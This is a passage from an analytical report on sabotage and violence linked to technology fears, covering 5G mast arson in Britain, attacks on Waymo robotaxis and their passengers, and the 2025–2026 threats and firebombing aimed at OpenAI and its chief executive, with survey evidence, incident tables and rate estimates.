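| Willing to commit listed violent acts | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Jolley and Paterson conclude that anger explains why belief is linked with violence. The anger results are statistically significant, but anger accounts for only about 2 percent of the link in the first row and 5 percent in the second. The rest is direct or goes through something they did not measure, such as fear. They suggest that asking about anger at a particular group, instead of anger in general, might show a larger effect.

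Their finding about paranoia has the same limitation. Anger did matter most for the most paranoid participants, as they report. But for willingness to copy the mast fires, the link through anger was 0.010 among highly paranoid people, 0.006 among people of average paranoia and about zero among the least paranoid. For justifying the fires, even the figure for highly paranoid people was only marginally significant.

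The link between belief and approval of the fires is more substantial, though it does not mean that believers were ready to commit arson. On a scale from 1 ("very unlikely") to 7 ("very likely"), the average score for willingness to do something similar was 1.23, so no more than 23 of the 601 participants can have answered 7. Extending the results to someone who believed the rumour completely gives a predicted score of about 2.2 for willingness and 4 for justification. A typical firm believer would have been neutral about whether the fires were justified, and unlikely to start one. This estimate is rough because few participants believed the rumour so strongly.

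Belief in the 5G rumour had almost no correlation with approval of violence for other purposes (0.03) or willingness to use it (−0.04). A general tendency to believe in conspiracies correlated weakly with both (0.17). This suggests that the rumour made a specific target seem legitimate to people who were not otherwise inclined to violence. Grayson fits this pattern better than Whitty.

### What a survey cannot show about acts

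A single survey cannot establish whether the rumour led people to approve of the fires or whether people who enjoyed seeing masts burn adopted a theory that excused it. Distrust of the government could also have led people both to believe the rumour and to approve of the fires.

A stated intention is also weak evidence of what someone will do. People may hide a willingness to commit a crime, or claim one as a joke. Nearly three quarters of the participants were women, but everyone charged with burning masts in the cases described here was a man.

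The main problem is that the attackers were so rare. Ofcom later reported that 159 base stations were attacked between February and July 2020. If three people carried out each attack, as at Kirkby, and nobody took part in more than one, there would have been 477 attackers among about 50 million British adults, or one in 105,000. A survey of 601 people would be very unlikely to include even one.

Ofcom also asked people in April what misinformation they had seen. In the third week of lockdown, half had seen some, and half of those, a quarter of all respondents, had seen the 5G theory, according to the BBC's *Ofcom: Covid-19 5G theories are 'most common' misinformation*. If the same was true of all adults, about one in 26,000 people who saw the theory took part in an attack. Most of those who saw it will not have believed it, so the rate among believers was higher, but still tiny.

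An experiment is better at separating cause from effect. In a 2020 experiment by Roland Imhoff and colleagues, people asked to imagine a society governed by conspiracies expressed more support for violent extremism. But they were only imagining how they would react, so the result concerns attitudes. Surveying the same people several times could show whether belief or anger came first, and Jolley and Paterson recommended both experiments and repeated surveys. To learn about the arsonists themselves, researchers would do better to compare those convicted with people from the same chat groups who never attacked anything.

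### Why the wave subsided

Several things happened at about the same time as the attacks slowed:

- **Online platforms acted.** Facebook had removed a group that encouraged users to share footage of damaged equipment by 3 April. A week later it said it was starting to delete false claims that 5G caused Covid-19, and YouTube said it would recommend such videos less.
- **Officials denied the rumour.** The culture ministry condemned "crackpot conspiracy theories" on 5 April, and two days later Ofcom (2020) said there was "no relationship whatsoever" between 5G and the virus. Ofcom also sanctioned a small radio station that had broadcast a guest's claim that 5G caused the pandemic.
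- **Police and companies responded.** According to the head of Vodafone UK, counter-terrorism police were investigating by 6 April. Operators added security, and in mid-April police arrested three men over a mast fire in Dagenham, east of London.

The end of lockdown is a poor explanation for the decline, which began earlier. Mobile UK reported fewer attacks over Easter than on the weekend before, and in early May a spokesman called daily attacks "very low now", but restrictions in England did not begin to ease until the middle of that month. Whitty was sentenced to prison on 8 June, which could have discouraged later attacks but not reduced those in April.

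The effects of the platforms, the official denials and the police are much harder to separate, because all three acted in the same ten days. The evidence on the platforms is mixed. Satariano and Alba found that anti-5G groups were still gaining hundreds of members on 10 April, when the attacks were already slowing. The share of people who saw misinformation about the virus also rose, from 46 percent in the first week of lockdown to 50 percent in the third. Removing posts that celebrated the fires could still have mattered more than reducing belief in the rumour, if people got the idea from the videos.

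The attacks might also have slowed without any intervention. Few people were willing to burn a mast, and most of them may have done so in the first two weeks. The timing alone gives little reason to credit any one measure. Weekly counts of attacks from several countries would help test these explanations, because Facebook changed its rules across many countries while police and lockdown policies varied.

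The attacks did not stop. According to 5Gradar's *Suspect in custody following arson attack on 5G mast*, arsonists destroyed a mast in Porth, Wales, in late September 2020, and the local MP blamed anti-5G protesters. Another Ofcom dataset lists 149 attacks between 1 April and 11 November 2020. Mobile UK had recorded 87 by late May, which leaves 62 over the next 24 weeks, or between two and three a week, close to the rate in late May. The two sources may count attacks differently, but the figures suggest that the attacks fell to a low, steady rate.

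### Attacks without a known motive

Ofcom's figure of 159 attacks is higher than Mobile UK's 87 because it covers more months and is not limited to arson. The operators told Ofcom that the attacks were associated with "anti-5G or similar campaigns". They also reported about 170,000 hours of lost service, an average of 45 days for each base station. This is longer than the 11 days at Kirkby, partly because operators sometimes had trouble reaching the damaged equipment.

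The figures for later years reveal less about motives. Ofcom explained in *Freedom of Information request* (2023) that the totals of 159 and 149 came from different datasets and that it could not confirm its information was accurate or complete. It released the dates and areas of mast attacks from November 2020 to January 2023, all recorded as arson or sabotage, but refused to speculate about why people had committed them. Confrontations with staff are labelled as 5G-related based on the engineer's account of the attacker's motive, which can include what the attacker shouted, but a burnt equipment box found the next morning provides much less evidence. Some people attack networks to steal batteries or copper cable, as ISPreview's *Two Men in Northern Ireland Charged Over 5G Mobile Mast Attacks* (2026) points out, and others are vandals with no cause.

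The longest series of recent attacks was in west Belfast. In September 2025 a detective told a court that police had linked 18 arson attacks there since 2023, nine of them since June, and expected the cost to be about £4 million. That is roughly £220,000 per attack, at least 15 times the damage at Kirkby. He said several people were responsible, acting either as a network or on conspiracy beliefs they shared in online chatrooms, according to the BBC's *'Conspiracy-driven' network may be behind 5G mast attacks*.

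The number of attacks is uncertain even in this one part of the city. *5G mast in west Belfast deliberately set on fire* cites the fire service as reporting 13 incidents involving masts in the area between January 2023 and December 2024. Adding the nine from summer 2025 makes 22, four more than the police total, so the police must have left out some of the earlier fires.

A 44-year-old man was in court charged with arson. His lawyer suggested that the man's beliefs about masts, even if nonsense, might give him a defence if he sincerely held them. In April 2026 police charged two men, aged 45 and 46, with arson and conspiracy to commit arson over the attacks of 2023 to 2025. No court has yet established whether the rumour had anything to do with those attacks.

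## Attacks on self-driving cars, 2018 to 2026

Many phone mast arsonists burned equipment that had nothing to do with 5G. People who attack self-driving cars usually know what they are hitting, since the cars have bulky roof sensors and often nobody in the driver's seat. Their reasons are harder to establish because few left a statement, and some may not have objected to the technology.

### From Chandler to Chinatown

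Waymo tested its vans in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with an employee behind the wheel. By the end of 2018, police there had recorded at least 21 incidents in about two years, according to The Arizona Republic. People threw rocks at the vans, slashed a tyre and tried to force vans off the road. One man pointed a revolver at a safety driver. He told police that he hated the cars and mentioned the pedestrian whom an Uber test car had killed in nearby Tempe that March.

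On 9 July 2022, a crowd in San Francisco's Mission District surrounded a Waymo car, climbed on it and spray-painted it. An employee was driving the car manually and steered it out of the crowd, according to InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California*. This was shortly after the Dolores Hill Bomb, an annual skateboarding event, so the crowd may have been more high-spirited than angry at Waymo.

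In the summer of 2023 a group called Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on them. The activists objected to cars in general and damaged nothing, so their protest was closer to civil disobedience than to sabotage. The campaign came shortly before state regulators voted, over the city's objections, to let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for rides at all hours. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes written objections from other residents, who said the cars ran red lights and stop signs, parked at bus stops and failed to give way to pedestrians. One resident called the cars "erratic, unpredictable, and at times in violation of traffic laws".

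In early 2025, neighbours of a Waymo charging station in Santa Monica who were disturbed by the cars' beeping blocked the entrance with cones, parked cars and their own bodies. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Santa Monica shooting is the latest violent incident involving Waymo's vehicles* reports that Waymo called the police at least six times and asked for a restraining order against one protester, which a judge refused. Nobody is reported to have broken anything.

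On 10 February 2024, people in a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown attacked and burned an empty Waymo car. Someone jumped on the bonnet and smashed the windscreen, and people clapped. Mollman (2024) describes a video in which the crowd cheers as someone attacks the windows with a skateboard. Others sprayed paint on the car, and someone set it alight by throwing a firework inside. Police later charged a juvenile with starting the fire. The Verge noted the next day that no news outlet seemed to have reported a motive.

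Four months later prosecutors charged a 36-year-old man with slashing the tyres of 17 Waymo cars in the Tenderloin. Some of the cars had riders aboard, but none were hurt, according to *San Francisco person accused of slashing tires of robotaxis*. In January 2025 a crowd in Beverly Grove, Los Angeles, tore a door off an unoccupied car and broke its windows. Police made no arrests.

### Los Angeles, June 2025

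On 8 June 2025, during protests against federal immigration raids, people in downtown Los Angeles smashed and spray-painted Waymo cars and set several on fire. Accounts differ on how many burned. Santa Monica Daily Press reported three of five, while NBC News' *Why Waymo cars became sitting ducks during the L.A. protests* reported all five. Waymo told Mathews (2025) that at least six cars had been damaged, including those that did not burn (*At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*). Analysts estimate that each car costs $150,000 to $200,000, so the loss would be $750,000 to $1 million if all five burned.

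No riders or employees were hurt, but burning even an empty robotaxi can injure firefighters or passers-by. Heat in a damaged lithium-ion battery can set off reactions that release more heat. Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025) reports that temperatures passed 1,000 degrees Celsius and that the batteries gave off hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas.

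The slogans on the cars were about immigration, which explains the protest but not why protesters attacked Waymo's cars. *Why Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles* (de Guzman and Sutherland, 2025) gives several explanations. Burning cars block traffic, an old protest tactic. Some social media users described the cars as part of a police surveillance state. That fear has some basis, because Los Angeles police had obtained footage from a Waymo car while investigating an unrelated hit-and-run. Waymo said the cars were attacked because they "happened to be present".

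Protesters also damaged Lime electric scooters, which don't film the street as a Waymo car does, so dislike of cameras cannot be the whole explanation. Adam Millard-Ball, who directs a transport institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, told NBC News that people attack robotaxis as symbols of inequality and of the power of large technology companies. His explanation fits the scooter damage better than dislike of cameras does, and so does Waymo's, since a crowd can reach both scooters and parked cars. No attacker has publicly given an explanation that would settle the question.

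### Passengers caught inside

Since early 2024, people have attacked stationary self-driving cars with passengers inside. In *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*, Pena (2024) interviewed Robert Moreno, who was riding with his husband when a person tried to cover the car's sensors. Later that year, a group spray-painted a car while three women screamed inside.

In January 2026 Doug Fulop was riding through San Francisco in a Waymo with two other passengers when a man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing near it, and that they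 would be all right with the doors locked. The attack lasted about six minutes, until bystanders began cheering the man on and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

On 9 May 2026, two men broke the windows of a self-driving car and climbed on it while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. According to the AI Incident Database, remote staff declined to move the car, and Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy. The attack lasted about ten minutes, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026).

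Some attacks on passengers have little to do with the car. In 2024, two men blocked a woman's Waymo to demand her phone number, which KQED reported as a passenger safety problem. In Santa Monica, someone shot and wounded two children sitting in a Waymo. The local paper listed the shooting among violent attacks on Waymo's cars, but police believed the attacker had targeted the children after an argument a few blocks away.

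### What the attackers wanted

The table covers twelve episodes from 2024 to 2026 that involved driverless cars. It leaves out harassment aimed only at a passenger, and one ambiguous fire. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire*, an empty Waymo in San Francisco caught fire on 4 July 2026 after driving through a lit firework. Fireworks were going off all over the city that night, so possibly nobody aimed one at the car.

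| Date | Place | What happened | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | San Francisco | A person tried to cover the sensors of a car with a couple inside | Unknown |
| February 2024 | San Francisco | A crowd burned an empty car in Chinatown | Crowd disorder |
| June 2024 | San Francisco | A man allegedly slashed the tyres of 17 cars | Unknown |
| 2024 | San Francisco | A group spray-painted a car with three women inside | Unknown, perhaps a prank |
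| January 2025 | Los Angeles | A crowd wrecked an empty car | Crowd disorder |
| May 2025 | Los Angeles | Five men on e-bikes surrounded a car and told the passenger to open it | Theft |
| June 2025 | Los Angeles and San Francisco | People damaged at least seven cars during the immigration protests | Political protest |
| July–August 2025 | San Francisco | A man allegedly damaged four cars | Unknown |
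| January 2026 | San Francisco | A man attacked a car with three passengers | Hostility to driverless cars |
| May 2026 | San Francisco | Two men smashed a car with a passenger inside | Unknown |
| July 2026 | Los Angeles | A man allegedly attacked a car and pulled devices from its roof | Unknown |
| September–November 2026 | Denver | A man allegedly threw eggs at cars about 30 times | Perhaps drivers' livelihoods |

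The attackers' own words or demands point to a motive in three of the twelve cases: the e-bike case, the immigration protests and the January 2026 attack. Only the January 2026 attacker said he objected to the lack of a driver. "Crowd disorder" describes the setting and is little guide to motive, since some people in a cheering crowd may hate Waymo and others may be drunk.

Waymo launched in Denver in September, and police soon suspected one man of stopping its cars with a Toyota and traffic cones, then pelting them with eggs. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the Toyota belonged to a company that provides cars for drivers of Lyft, a ride-hailing service that competes with Waymo. It is plausible that the man was worried about his income, but this is a guess based on the car's registration, and he could have had other reasons.

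If he does object to losing work, he has few local remedies. Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025) notes that a 2017 Colorado law stops cities and counties from making their own rules for driverless cars. Drivers elsewhere have complained through official channels. In Wuhan, China, a taxi company petitioned the transport authorities in 2024 to limit the technology company Baidu's robotaxis, which it blamed for its drivers' falling incomes. The petition and the man with eggs do not amount to a movement of machine-breakers.

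Anger at blocked streets is well documented among officials and residents, but none of the twelve attackers is known to have mentioned it. Waymo cars stalled across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025 and again on the night of 4 July 2026. Mayor Daniel Lurie then wrote to the state's transportation secretary, asking for rules on major events and for Waymo to "prove it before you deploy it". Barmann reports that he did not seek a ban. People with this grievance know whom to write to, which may be part of the reason they send letters and are not among those arrested.

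### Why an empty car is an easy target

A robotaxi stops if moving might hit someone, which makes it a stationary target for an attacker, and a crowd around it can block every way out. Remote staff will not override the rule while somebody is close by, and passengers cannot take the wheel. The car targeted by a crowd in the Mission District in 2022 got away because an employee was driving it.

An empty car has no one inside who can be hurt, plead with the attackers or fight back, and this may weaken people's inhibitions. After self-driving cars were burned in Los Angeles, Samuel Sinyangwe, a racial justice organizer, asked online whether people calling the burnings violent would next demand justice for robot dogs. He took no part in the attacks, but an attacker could easily use the same argument to justify them. The argument fails when a passenger is inside, and someone running up to a car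 at night may not check.

Researchers have found that people sometimes attack robots for fun. In *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (2016), Nomura, Kanda and colleagues interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had kicked, punched or otherwise seriously mistreated a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Most had been curious about how it would react or had enjoyed themselves. The study is only suggestive about adults, but its findings fit the attacks that drew applause. People who hit a robot are not necessarily expressing a view of automation.

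*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) treats the problem as one of security, because people can exploit a robot's behaviour as well as its software. It cites the harassment of Waymo's cars and a man's attack on a security robot in Silicon Valley. *REVIVE* (2026) addresses damage to the equipment, proposing a system to detect vandalism and help a car's cameras recover from it. Such a system would not prevent people from blocking a car by standing in front of it.

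Changing the rule would be risky. Staff watching a video feed would have to judge whether the person at the bumper was an attacker, a drunk or somebody asking for help, and a mistake could kill someone. Waymo estimates that its cars had 87 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is the company's own estimate and covers all aspects of its driving, so it does not isolate the effect of the stopping rule. But the only bodily harm reported to a passenger in the twelve episodes is Watson's possible cut, and on injuries alone, stopping looks like the better policy.

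Passengers disagree about whether a driver would have helped. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, the passenger in the e-bike case, thought a driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. The men gave up after about five minutes, and he found it reassuring that the car was filming them. Staying put may work better in a robbery than when an attacker wants to break in and kill the passengers.

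### Attacks per mile

Waymo publishes its mileage but no count of attacks, so a rate has to rely on reported cases. The company had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In the episodes up to that date, people damaged or allegedly damaged at least 33 of its driverless cars:

- 17 in the tyre-slashing case
- 7 during the protests of June 2025
- 5 in cases against the man charged in August 2025, including an earlier one still before the courts
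- 4 in Chinatown, Beverly Grove, the spray-painting and the attack on Watson's car

33 damaged cars ÷ 271.3 million miles ≈ 0.12 per million miles, or one for every 8.2 million miles

| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Damaged cars | Miles per damaged car |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 26 | 3.2 million |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 7 | 9.6 million |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0 | – |
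| Austin and Atlanta | 29.7 million | 0 | – |
| All | 271.3 million | 33 | 8.2 million |

The zero for Phoenix is surely too low, since the Chandler incidents show that people there attack the cars. San Francisco has many technology reporters and a prosecutor who issues press releases, whereas a broken mirror in Phoenix might appear only in a repair log. The total of 33 is therefore a minimum, and differences in news coverage probably explain part of the gap between cities.

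If the allegations are true, two men account for 22 of the 33 cars. Counting each man's cars as one episode gives seven episodes in 271.3 million miles, or about one every 39 million.

Whether the rate of damage to Waymo's cars rose or fell from 2024 to 2025 depends on a single case. Waymo gave about 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, while the number of damaged cars fell from 19 to 13. The rate therefore fell from 3.8 damaged cars per million rides to 0.9. Without the 2024 tyre-slashing case, it more than doubled, from 0.4 to 0.9. Neither comparison is a sound basis for saying that hostility to robotaxis is rising or falling.

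Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo's cars are adding about 4 million miles a week, which would bring the total to roughly 360 million by early December 2026. If an egging counts the same as a fire, adding the 30 Denver eggings and the July attack in Los Angeles gives 64 cases, or one every 5.6 million miles. That rate would be nearly 50% higher than in June, almost entirely because of one man's eggings.

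Miles are also a poor measure of exposure, because most of the reported attacks were on cars that had stopped, often at night or near a crowd. A million miles in quiet suburbs would add little risk. Hours spent in busy districts after dark would be a better measure, but Waymo does not publish them.

The risk to passengers per ride is small. Two of the 2025 episodes involved a car with a passenger, or one in every 7.5 million rides. Even if reporters missed 99 of every 100 such cases, the risk would be one in 75,000. These figures fit Waymo's description of the attack on Fulop as a "rare occurrence", though the risk is higher for someone riding through central San Francisco late on a Saturday than for the average rider.

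### Footage, charges and suspended service

Each Waymo car has 29 cameras, so the police often have better evidence against a vandal than they would after an attack on an ordinary taxi. The OECD notes that onboard cameras recorded the tyre-slashings, and police in Denver have photos and video of the suspected egg-thrower. The cameras have not prevented attacks by people who did not care about being filmed or were hidden by a crowd. They may even provoke some attacks, if the theories about surveillance are right.

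Waymo decides who gets the footage from its cars. It said in 2023 that it reviews police requests to make sure they are legally valid. When Watson asked for the recording of the attack on him, Waymo refused, saying he had given no proper legal justification. Barmann adds that San Francisco police classified the attack as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges.

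The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) lists four incidents between 4 July and 11 August 2025, two of them less than half an hour apart. In the last, the man allegedly stamped on the windscreen of an occupied car until it caved in. He was already on release in other cases, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo, and prosecutors asked the court to hold him until trial. In July 2026 Los Angeles police arrested a man whom a bystander had filmed on top of a car, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

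Crowds are harder to prosecute. Five days after the Los Angeles fires, the police had arrested no one for them, and the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives took over the investigation.

A spokesman for the Denver district attorney said that without damage there appeared to be no crime, though officials were still collecting evidence and talking to the city attorney about other ways to stop the man egging Waymo's cars. Waymo disagrees, because it has to take the cars out of service and clean them. Stumpf gives the cost as up to $2,000, while Tangermann says the incidents cost roughly $2,000 in total, which would be about $67 per car for 30 cars. Egging a car is a borderline case of sabotage, but stopping the cars 30 times is clearly an attempt to obstruct the service.

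Waymo's other main response has been to withdraw its cars. After the June 2025 fires it stopped serving downtown Los Angeles but kept running elsewhere in the city, as 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* reported. The following weekend, before nationwide protests against President Trump, it extended the suspension to several neighbouring cities and temporarily stopped service in San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Removing the cars protected them and any passengers, but it also let a few attackers in one city interrupt service in four others.

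The withdrawals caused a new grievance. Waymo kept refusing rides to parts of San Francisco's Mission District, a historically Latino and working-class area, even on quiet mornings, while Uber and Lyft still went there. Some people online called this "redlining", after the old practice of refusing home loans to predominantly Black neighbourhoods. Waymo said the limits were a temporary precaution.

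These suspensions differ from the ones that followed faults in Waymo's driving. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) covers a state order in November 2026 that did not follow an attack. The company linked the order to its cars' recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

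## Violence and threats against AI companies and their staff, 2025 and 2026

Most people who attacked a robotaxi damaged a car and left no explanation, but those who threatened or attacked AI organizations in 2025 and 2026 revealed more about their motives. One allegedly wrote a three-part document about killing the head of OpenAI, and a group in Montreal sprayed slogans on a wall. Some critics blame such violence on warnings that AI could cause human extinction, and the known cases allow a rough first check of that claim.

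### The OpenAI lockdown, November 2025

Shortly before 11 a.m. on 21 November 2025, San Francisco police took an emergency call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices. That afternoon the company told its staff in the city to stay inside. An internal message named an activist from Stop AI, a small protest group that wants a ban on AI more capable than humans, and claimed he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". He had been on the company's premises before. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, he may also have tried to get weapons.

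Wired reported the lockdown the same day, and no attack followed. The threat is harder to confirm, because the company's message cited only "our information".

Fortune (2026) reports that in the same period a cofounder of Stop AI disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders, Matthew Hall, in an internal dispute. The cofounder had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence during the dispute. He was still missing in mid-April 2026.

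### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco owned by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but hurt nobody. Less than 90 minutes later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested the man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the headquarters. Prosecutors accuse him of both attacks.

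These details come from *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement. The statement had to show only probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that Moreno-Gama had committed the crimes, and the agent left out facts that did not serve that purpose. It gives one side's version, which no defence lawyer had yet challenged.

Someone fired shots near Altman's home two days after the firebombing. Without evidence that the shooter was aiming at Altman or his house, the shots do not belong in a list of attacks on AI companies.

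Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with trying to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten, according to the US Department of Justice (2026). The firearm charge refers to the firebomb, because federal law classifies incendiary devices as firearms. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) also lists state charges of arson, attempted arson of an occupied building and several other crimes. It alleges that he travelled from Texas with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets, and that he meant to murder Altman and anyone else in the house.

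Federal prosecutors charged the night's events as an attack on property, and state prosecutors charged them as an attack on people as well. His public defender, Diamond Ward, rejects the state's description. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* quotes her accusing the authorities of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" to win a billionaire's support. The physical damage, a burnt gate, is consistent with either description. Attempted murder requires an intention to kill. On that question, the prosecution can cite the time of night, the threat that the guards reported and the document he was carrying, while the defence can cite his mental state.

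Ward says Moreno-Gama has a history of autism and mental illness, and was working at a pizzeria and attending community college before the attack. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. Judge Kenneth Wine kept him in jail before trial, citing the "lengthy" time he had spent preparing. According to Courthouse News, the judge accepted that Moreno-Gama might be "seriously mentally ill" but put public safety first.

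By July Ward was saying that he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which gives some defendants treatment instead of a trial, but his lawyers were not asking for it at that stage. No court had ruled on his guilt when the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to test whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial.

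It is not certain that he acted alone. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that police were looking for a young woman who they thought might be a co-conspirator, because she had phoned his hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. The call is weak evidence, since a friend who knew nothing of any plan could have made it. But until police identify her, the conclusion that he acted alone is provisional.

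### What the document argued

Police found a three-part document on Moreno-Gama. According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama apparently wrote it himself and seems to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college on the day of the attack.

The first part, "Your Last Warning", carries his name and states that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. It also gives the names and addresses of people he took to be board members, chief executives and investors in AI. Lubrano treats the phrase "lead by example" in this part as a sign of propaganda of the deed. The full sentence supports this reading, since the writer reasoned that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to show that he was sincere. On this evidence, he meant the attack partly to encourage more attacks.

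The second part, "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", is about the danger the writer believed AI posed to humanity. The third is a letter to Altman, "if you make it". The letter says that if Altman survived "by some miracle", the writer would take this as a divine sign that Altman should redeem himself.

As a plan for preventing extinction, this makes as little sense as Kaczynski's bombings did, because someone else would have taken over Altman's work. It makes more sense if the writer expected many readers to follow him, which would explain both the list and the emails. The letter fits that explanation less well, because the writer's hope that Altman would repent concerned one man's soul and had little to do with strategy.

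A Fortune profile (2026) called the accused an "AI doomer", a mocking name for someone who expects AI to kill everyone. Ward does not dispute that he feared AI. Newsday (2026) quotes her as saying that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger. If that is right, he already believed in the danger while he was campaigning lawfully, so the belief alone cannot explain why he turned to violence. Something else changed, perhaps his health or his confidence in peaceful measures. A trial could show which, if lawyers on either side present his earlier writings in chronological order.

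### Broken windows in Montreal, September 2026

Late on 15 September 2026, about ten people smashed several windows and sprayed graffiti at the Montreal offices of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute. This was hours before the opening of All In, a large AI conference that Mila had helped organize. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby and were reviewing surveillance footage to identify the others, according to MTL Blog's *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026).

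Wilkins adds that vandals also damaged a nearby building belonging to an AI company, and that police later released the woman without conditions. He described the offices as "ransacked", which suggests a break-in, but the police described only broken windows and graffiti. On their account, this was an attack on empty property at night, much less harmful than a firebomb at an occupied house.

The next afternoon, opponents of the conference held a demonstration nearby. PASC (2026), an activist group, had published a call to join it and to "organize autonomously" against the summit and "the AI hell world" its organizers were building. The phrase "organize autonomously" could cover anything from painting a banner to breaking a window. It is common on the radical left and does not show that whoever wrote the call was involved in the damage at Mila.

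The demonstrators had varied reasons. Maari (2026), in *On vit dans une dystopie*, interviewed a woman from Sherbrooke, a city east of Montreal, who had come to oppose a huge data center planned there, 600 metres from the nearest houses. She complained about water, electricity and noise, and about the use of data centers for surveillance and for choosing military targets in Gaza, Iran and Lebanon. Jacob Pirro, an environmental activist and former Green Party candidate who was there as a volunteer medic, said that nobody was listening to people like him.

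Some in the crowd wore masks and chanted "burn down data centers", which someone had spray-painted the night before. Chanting the slogan at a rally is speech, and it does not mean that the protesters took part in the vandalism.

The demonstration ended in a clash with police. William Wilson, a freelance photojournalist, says that officers pepper-sprayed him, pushed him to the ground, kicked him and hit him with batons, although he had identified himself as press. He spent about eight hours in hospital with bruises and cuts but no major injury.

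### How the campaign groups responded

After the attack on Altman's home, reporters turned their attention to groups that campaign against AI development. Fortune focused on Stop AI and PauseAI. PauseAI wants governments to halt work on the most powerful systems until developers can make them safe. Villalobos's statement does not mention any group.

Stop AI replied on 14 April that it had always kept to nonviolence and had removed both the missing cofounder and another cofounder, Guido Reichstadter, in 2025. One would expect a group that takes nonviolence seriously to remove a man who had reportedly argued for abandoning it.

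Stop AI's rule forbids violence but does not require members to obey every law. Reichstadter went to jail in early December 2025 for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises, after an earlier arrest. Nobody in that case alleged that he hurt anyone, and his conduct is closer to civil disobedience than to sabotage. Stop AI's most conspicuous action was legal. In November 2025 a member of its defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr.

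PauseAI relies mainly on lobbying and lawful demonstrations. Jeremy Eliosoff, a Canadian member who attended the Montreal rally, told Maari that recent whistleblowers had worried him and that he was glad the public was becoming aware of the risks. Other people at the rally chanted about burning data centers.

A group's rules on nonviolence bind only its members, but the danger may come from someone who has just left or who never joined. Expelling a man who talks about violence protects the group's reputation, but it may cut him off from the people best placed to talk him out of it. A group that expels someone for this reason should probably also warn the police and the likely targets.

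### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

The warnings are mainstream. Many researchers fear that an AI system far more capable than humans could pursue its own goals and that nobody could stop it. In May 2023 Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some recent warnings are much blunter. In September 2026, shortly before the vandalism in Montreal, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said, by Maari's account, that AI would kill everyone by the end of the decade.

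A Techdirt essay bases its case against such language on the activist from the November lockdown, who had said that almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". If he was right, injuring a few employees would be a small harm by comparison. The essay urges people to confront the social process that turns an abstract fear of technology into threats against those who build it.

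The reasoning from the warning to the violence has four steps:

1. This company is going to kill everyone.
2. It is permissible to hurt people to prevent that.
3. Hurting these people would prevent it.
4. Nothing lawful would.

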